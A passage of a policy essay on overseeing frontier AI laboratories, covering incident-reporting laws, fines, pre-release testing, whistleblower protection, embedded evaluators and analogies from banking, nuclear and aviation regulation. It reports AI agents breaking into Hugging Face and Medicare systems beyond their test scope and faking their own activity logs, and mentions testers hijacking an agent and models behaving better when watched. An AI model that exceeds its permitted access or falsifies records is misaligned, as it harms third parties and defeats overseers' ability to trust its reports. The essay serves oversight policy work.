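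None of the three laws has much of an enforcement record. New York's has not taken effect, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers for only a few months. In February, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments, as Fortune (2026) reported. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local (2026).

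### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

At the same hearing, an official from the emergency office said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the agents at Hugging Face caused none of these. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

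KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes only deception during an evaluation designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In late August, after the official had spoken, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. There is therefore at least an argument that OpenAI should have reported the incident. Whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and the state needs many of the facts that a report would contain to make that judgement.

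New York borrowed much of California's wording, so its shorter deadline may not help in a similar case. The EU code would probably have covered the break-in, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from physical harm.

In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attacks that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face case and would not require a death. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the state's legislative session, so legislators had little time to act on it.

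### How long the news took

OpenAI's engineers saw the traffic in May, but the company did not understand it until July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, KQED reports. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July, between 51 and 81 days after its engineers first saw the traffic, depending on the date in May.

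In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. A 72-hour deadline counted from the event would have expired on 21 June, and a 15-day deadline on 3 July. But the American deadlines run from the time a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one happened, and the two Australian dates do not show when OpenAI found out. If it learned of the access on 8 September, it could have told the government on 10 September and still met a 72-hour deadline.

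These deadlines shorten the time between discovering an incident and reporting it, but do little to speed up discovery. Searching old records can help. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 existing records of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

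A law could require developers to search their logs at set intervals and send a brief notice when staff find activity they cannot explain. Most of those notices would be false alarms, so the state would need people to sort them. The decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would be less demanding, and it would also cover the choice to treat an incident as minor. An investigator could then at least see who had looked at the traffic in May and why they did not act on it.

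Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly established this. The company gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, access to internal records, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

State officials have tried to learn more through their general powers. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly four months after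 the company announced the break-in. His office said the company had still not answered detailed questions about such attacks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July and promised to keep sharing information with Bonta's office. Officials can use a subpoena to obtain documents that a company would not volunteer, but they must first know enough to ask for them, and four months is a long time to wait for answers about systems that are still running.

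### When a fine deters

The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the practices he calls risky. Losing those profits could matter much more to the company than the penalties.

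The economist Gary Becker set out the usual way to think about whether companies obey rules in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it would gain from breaking it.

Suppose a laboratory skips a required step to release a model early, and selling the model raises its revenue by 20 per cent. If its annual revenue is T, each day gained is worth 0.20T/365. The EU's maximum fine is 0.03T. If detection is certain, the fine cancels the gain from 365 × 0.03/0.20 days, or about 55 days. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the expected fine cancels the gain from about 27 days. A laboratory that expected to gain three months would skip the step in either case.

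A fixed fine of $1 million has almost no effect on a company as large as Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. At that size, the European fine could reach about $2 billion, and each day of head start would be worth about $37 million. The $1 million fine would therefore cancel the gain from about 39 minutes of head start if detection were certain, or about 20 minutes if the chance of detection were 50%. California would have to prove about 2,000 separate violations to match the European maximum.

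The same calculation applies to hiding an incident. If disclosure would force the company to delay the model by two weeks, it would gain 14 days of extra revenue by staying silent. A 3 per cent fine would deter the company if the chance of detection were above about 26 per cent, but a $1 million fine would not, even if detection were certain.

These figures are rough because they treat all the extra revenue as profit. If half of it went on computing power and other costs, the European fine would cancel 110 days of head start instead of 55. But the EU bases its fine on the previous year's turnover, so if a company's revenue had tripled since then, the 55 days would fall to 18. Three per cent is also the maximum, and regulators may well impose less.

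The calculation omits lawsuits, lost customers and orders to withdraw a model, any of which could cost more than the fine. It also omits the lasting advantage a company may gain by being first. It assumes that the company knows it is breaking the rule, so it cannot explain a case like the traffic in May. A fine could still encourage better monitoring if the law penalised companies for failing to look as well as for failing to report.

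Raising the chance of detection has the same effect as raising the fine. Legislators who cannot agree on a larger penalty could therefore pay for more inspectors or make it safer for employees to report violations.

### Testing before release

Officials who test a model themselves do not have to rely on its developer's results, but in the United States they can test one only if the developer agrees. The voluntary 30-day pathway in President Trump's June order was apparently a response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed the first CAISI testing agreements in August 2024, when the centre had a different name, and promised it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year the centre and the UK institute jointly tested a new version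 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their public release.

Government testers depend on developers for access. OpenAI reports that in 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that misled the agent, which let the testers take control about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one working day. OpenAI gave the UK institute deeper access to test its safeguards against biological misuse, including versions of the models with some protections removed and non-public details of its monitoring system. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

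Government testers can therefore find real problems that a company has missed, and a company has good reason to let them in. But 30 days is a short time to learn a new system, design tests, report the results and check the fixes. By comparison, Apollo Research, a firm that tests whether models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

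Short tests are particularly likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, testers who run it 200 times have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. If customers then ran the model a million times, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

State testers usually see the model but not the full record of how the company trained it or how its staff use it. They have no general right to search the company's logs for earlier incidents, and they cannot block a release, though some proposals would let them.

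Testing just before release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the laboratory. One of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was not yet public, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. State testers who waited for the finished model would have missed the incident. They would need access during training, or at least prompt reports on the company's own tests, to catch something similar.

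New York is adding its own testing centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times CAISI's annual budget, although the money may have to last for years. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. However, the duties state officials have announced for companies under the RAISE Act do not include handing over models for testing, so this centre may also depend on companies' goodwill.

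### What employees can safely disclose

An employee can tell officials about a problem that no one thought to test for. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. The company may not punish them for reporting or sign a contract that prevents them from doing so. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of the law but may not cover a danger that breaks no law.

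An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. In the EU, whistleblower protections have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

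These rules are partly a response to exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024, under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Such a threat can keep people silent even if the company never carries it out.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the company actually fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

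Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he also worried OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' public letter described. In the statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It did not explain what the three had done, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

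Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A laboratory must protect some secrets, such as details of unpatched security flaws, and an employee who shared them carelessly could do real harm. The company signed an agreement with METR in November, so Balesni's fear about that relationship has not come true so far. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from dealing with outside investigators. Staff saw colleagues who had done so lose their jobs, and they still do not know which conversations would be safe.

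Under SB 53, employees can make protected disclosures only to certain people and bodies, and METR is not among them. Korbak's internal warnings could qualify for protection if he reasonably believed that the danger was specific and substantial, but a court would have to decide whether they had contributed to his dismissal. Legislators could make the choice clearer for employees by adding approved outside evaluators to the permitted recipients and setting rules on what secrets those evaluators may receive.

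Confidentiality terms restrict the evaluators too. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but a worried employee cannot count on Apollo to make a warning public. The employee could take the warning to California's attorney general instead. His office may pass it to the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law.

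## Placing independent examiners inside the laboratory

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the laboratory (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to the plan at once, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it.

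An examiner inside the company can learn things that no test of a finished model will show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. For example, an outside tester cannot tell whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of a model its staff are running, or what the staff do when an alarm goes off.

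### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

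METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. These terms came out of a negotiation. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open.

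So far, only METR has this much freedom at Anthropic. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- The second tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it may challenge.
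- The third tier, which METR occupies, adds employee-like access.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI decides access separately for each assessment. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes this, though he thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

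| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff-level tools and offices, with three kinds of information excluded | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI approves | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from one large run |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Tied to the assessment |
| Payment | Evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially | OpenAI's 2025 policy offers pay regardless of results | Same policy; assessors may decline the pay |
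| Publication | No veto; METR can dispute redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Dismissal | No statute obliges Anthropic to keep METR | The pilot ends unless both sides renew it | No statute obliges OpenAI to keep METR |
| Power to stop work | None | None | None |

The entries on payment come from general policies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and that some decline.

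OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

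The terms of Apollo's new agreement with OpenAI are still better than the ones they replaced. Under the contracts OpenAI described in 2025, assessors had to submit their work for written approval before publishing, and even the outputs of an unreleased model counted as confidential. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI had not used the review to change METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Apollo's agreement rules out withholding information just because it is unfavourable. It also lets Apollo explain publicly what it could not examine, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. But OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to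 trust Apollo without seeing that evidence.

### The trial run at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

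The evaluators found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

According to METR, one of its researchers had earlier spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems, and also found new weaknesses. So one or two people can find real problems in three weeks, at least in systems that no outsider has examined before. It's harder to say what they missed. The OpenAI exercise also assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while the company was already expanding it. An examiner who stayed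 could have checked the repairs and the new parts.

### What bank examination achieves

The best evidence that examiners change behaviour comes from the relocation of a bank supervisor. In 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, which supervised savings banks in five southern states, moved to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went with it, and the number of examinations fell by about a third. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared the savings banks it supervised with others. The rules had not changed, but the banks that lost their examiners grew faster and made riskier loans, and their failures later cost more. A collapse in oil prices in 1986 hurt the same region, so the failures are weaker evidence than the earlier risk-taking.

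*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less. It compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, on which supervisors spend more time, with equally big banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. If the finding held for AI, embedded examiners could reduce danger without greatly reducing laboratories' growth or profits. But unlike a bank's riskiest loans, which are often bad business anyway, a laboratory's riskiest model may be its most valuable product.

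Who does the examining also matters. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks, on a 12- or 18-month schedule that the banks do not choose. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this alternation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners, and more banks failed where state examiners were more lenient.

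These studies support examination in general, but they don't show that examiners are more effective when they work on site. The examiners studied also had legal powers that METR and Apollo lack. A bank that ignored an examiner could eventually face a fine or an order, and that threat may explain much of the effect.

Even examiners with those powers can fail to use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's own review that April found that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and had not acted quickly enough to make it fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for its peers. It had broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017.

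In the summer of 2022, supervisors lowered their rating of the bank's management and began drafting an agreement that would have required improvements. They had still not finished it when the bank collapsed more than six months later. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. An evaluator embedded in a laboratory could do the job well and still face the same delay, because no one is required to act on the findings by a certain date.

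### Residents at nuclear plants and in Soviet arms factories

American nuclear power stations are a closer model than banks for examining technical work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at them in 1978 and extended the scheme to every site after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each site normally has at least two inspectors, who may each stay there for up to seven years. They live nearby, walk through the plant, listen to the operators' meetings and choose what to look at. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices join them for inspections that need particular expertise.

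NRC regulations have long required nuclear plant operators to give resident inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Operators pay fees to the government, which pays the inspectors, and an operator cannot dismiss an inspector whose findings it dislikes.

A nuclear plant with several hundred workers has only two resident inspectors, so METR's team of six at Anthropic may be less inadequate than some critics think. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Krell sells security services and may therefore favour more auditing, but he has a point about the workload.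 The NRC's inspectors follow an established programme at reactors whose designs change little from year to year, while METR's team has to devise its methods as what it is examining changes.

The Soviet armed forces stationed officers in the factories that made their weapons. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison studied these military representatives in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (2006). A Soviet arms factory usually had little competition and could most easily meet its required production plan by cutting quality. An officer who saw only the finished guns might not spot defects until the guns failed in use. The representatives therefore inspected the work inside the factory and could reject anything substandard.

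The power to reject weapons gave the representatives real influence, since rejected weapons did not count as delivered. It also led to bargaining, because a representative who rejected everything defective would leave the army short of weapons and share the blame. Markevich and Harrison describe an unofficial compromise in which quality recovered but quantity fell, and both sides hid it from Stalin. The representatives did their job fairly well, but Stalin, who relied on them, did not get an accurate account of what was happening.

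A minister who relies on embedded evaluators could be misled if a laboratory agrees to fix a flaw on the condition that the evaluators leave it out of their report. The model would become safer, but the minister would still believe that the laboratory's own checks work. Requiring evaluators to report every serious flaw, including those the laboratory has already fixed, would make such a bargain harder to strike.

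### Capture

Capture occurs when an overseer drifts toward serving the interests of those it oversees. It usually has more ordinary causes than bribery. Examiners may hope to work for the company later. They may rely on its staff for explanations, or on its goodwill for access. They may also come to like the people they see every day and to share their view of what is reasonable.

The hope of a job is the easiest of these to see. In 2002 the federal examiner in charge of Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank. Senate investigators later found that, while examining the bank, he had argued against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering. Congress responded in 2004 by barring senior examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from working for a bank they had recently been responsible for examining. But the prospect of a job can also make examiners stricter,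 because a bank may want to hire someone who has shown they understand the rules. Agarwal and his co-authors found no evidence that the hope of a job explained why state examiners were more lenient. They found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources.

A shared outlook is harder to measure, and it can develop quickly. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. He found staff who were afraid to speak up and deferred to the banks. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

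Capture can also reach the officials above the examiner. In 2001 NRC staff suspected that reactors like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio had cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. They drafted an order for the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the plant's owner expense. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. Resident inspectors working at the plant while the corrosion grew had also missed it.

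Because an honest examiner can also be lenient, a single favourable report is no proof of capture. Some patterns over time are more telling:

- findings become milder between the first draft and the published report;
- the examiner's ratings are regularly better than those of a second examiner who saw the same evidence;
- warnings stay open for months without any consequence;
- examiners defend the company's reasons for delay before anyone has checked them.

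A government could look for the first pattern only if it had the drafts, so it would need to require evaluators to keep them.

METR has some of the risk factors. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some laboratory staff also work. He argues that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic also chose METR and can end the arrangement.

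In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that a staff survey on how much the company's models speed up research had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. The review is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding threatened to delay a launch worth billions, or if Anthropic hinted that it might not renew the team's access.

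Governments have three main remedies for capture, and each has a cost.

Rotation limits the time an examiner has to form loyalties, but it also discards what the examiner has learned. An inspector who takes a year to learn a plant and stays for seven spends one-seventh of the posting learning, while Apollo's team would spend a quarter of its four months at OpenAI learning if it needed a month to find its way around. Rotation also doesn't prevent a shared outlook if the replacement comes from the same circle. Laboratories change quickly, so knowledge of them goes out of date sooner than knowledge of a reactor, and postings of two or three years might be a sensible compromise.

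Examiners paid from outside the company need not fear losing a client. The NRC's arrangement achieves this by passing the operators' money through the government. An evaluator that refuses payment, as some of OpenAI's assessors have, gains some of the same independence, but it still relies on the company for the access it needs to do its work and attract donors. A public body that collected a levy and decided who could enter would remove both kinds of dependence.

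A second evaluator is a strong safeguard only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each have a 30 per cent chance of playing down a serious problem. If their judgements are independent, the chance that both do so is 9 per cent. If they share friends, donors and assumptions, so that the second plays down four out of five of the problems the first does, the chance is 24 per cent. Hiring METR, Apollo and Redwood together is therefore less of a safeguard than hiring three evaluators whose judgements are independent. A government testing body, or an examiner from aviation or banking, would probably know less about AI but would be less likely to have the same blind spots.

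The state must also decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. At the banks that Agarwal and his co-authors studied, the lenient examiner partly reversed the strict one's work about a year later. The state could prevent this with a rule that the stricter finding stands until someone has answered it in writing, though the rule would also cause some unnecessary delays.

### The fear of leaks to rivals

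Laboratories reasonably worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even an honest researcher who learned at one company that a training method did not work could find it hard to forget this while advising the other.

However, laboratories already leak more information through researchers, who regularly move between them. Most employers in California cannot legally stop staff from joining a competitor. A senior engineer who changes jobs knows far more about how to build a model than an evaluator who spent four months studying how the company monitors one.

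The agreements also show that evaluators can have deep access without having complete access. They rarely need to know a model's exact architecture to find out whether staff ignored a warning. They can work on the company's devices and leave them in the building, as METR and Redwood did in the summer. An evaluator with two clients could keep a separate team for each and bar its staff from joining a rival laboratory for a year. Redaction is harder, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A neutral official who could see the original text would be better placed to settle disputes over redactions than either the company or the evaluator.

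Government examiners routinely see the secrets of competing companies. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. That threat won't stop every leak, and a foreign intelligence service would find a team that worked in several laboratories an attractive target. But if a contract is enough for a laboratory to trust the METR team, the laboratory has little reason to object to a government examiner who could be prosecuted for leaking.

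### Turning a private agreement into state oversight

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. All three depend at present on the company. To make the evaluators part of state oversight, a legislature would need to change six things:

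- Access would be a legal right, with penalties for obstruction, as it is at nuclear plants.
- A public body would appoint the evaluators, and only that body could dismiss them.
- A levy on frontier developers would pay for the work.
- Evaluators would report serious findings to the public body at the same time as to the company.
- Any employee could speak to them privately, with protection from retaliation.
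- The company would have to respond to each serious finding by a fixed date, and the public body would have to decide whether the response was good enough.

The last of these addresses what went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. Without it, the state would only accumulate more unresolved warnings.

The cost would be small. If one examiner cost $400,000 a year, including support, six examiners at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $14.4 million a year. This is more than CAISI's budget, but each company's share would be $2.4 million, which Anthropic earns in about 19 minutes. Finding 36 qualified people would be harder than paying them. A state could begin by appointing the existing private teams and add its own staff as it trained them.

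Public appointment would bring a new risk, because a government that wanted its laboratories to move faster could choose lenient examiners or suppress their reports. CAISI's recent troubles show how vulnerable such a body can be. The law could protect the examiners' reports by requiring that they go to Congress unaltered, as the weapons laboratory directors' yearly letters do. Private evaluators who can publish without permission also give the public a way to check on the state, so ending METR's agreement when creating a public one would be a mistake.

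The EU AI Act already provides some of the necessary legal powers. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and demand access to the model's source code. But the powers to appoint experts and access source code are for evaluating a model, and the Act does not create resident examiners who could sit in a laboratory's offices, read its internal messages and ask engineers about unusual traffic.

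## Relying on company certifiers and paid auditors

No government could easily hire enough specialists to check every important decision in a complex industry, so governments rely on specialists whom companies pay. They can authorise some of a company's own employees to certify its work on the state's behalf, or require the company to hire an outside auditor.

### Boeing's delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let private engineers certify aircraft on its behalf for decades. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. The FAA used to appoint the Boeing engineers who acted for it, but under a program that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. By the late 2010s, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about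 1,500 of these engineers, or about 33 each.

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added flight control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The original version could move it by up to 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also act repeatedly on the reading of a single sensor.

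By then the FAA had delegated most of the certification work on the aircraft, including much of the work on MCAS. The officials who decided what pilots must learn did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. (A jury acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

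Boeing's delegates did not warn the FAA either, though several knew about a 2012 simulator test. A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in the test, and had judged the result catastrophic. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the delegates who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

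False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Delegation explains only part of this. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a software fix, but the agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

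In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each delegate and provide an adviser from its own staff, and managers who interfere with delegates face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features. But in February 2024 an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's managers could still punish delegates through pay and furlough rankings.

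A month before that report, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. The FAA then limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The FAA had taken over issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing's delegates issue them again in alternate weeks. If officials regularly find more defects in their own weeks, they will have reason to suspect that the delegates are missing some.

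AI laboratories already certify themselves in a sense, since their staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's own safety framework. A government that made those employees its delegates would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which had its own safety standards and could ground an aircraft. It would also need to watch for changes made after an assessment. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the certification process, and a laboratory can give a model new tools or remove a filter in an afternoon. A delegate's certificate should therefore lapse when the company makes such a change.

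### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor may depend on the company for business, though not for a career. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing that relationship would change what auditors report. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996.

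Under the existing rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could be barred from working. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements at most plants, and some auditors had apparently not taken them.

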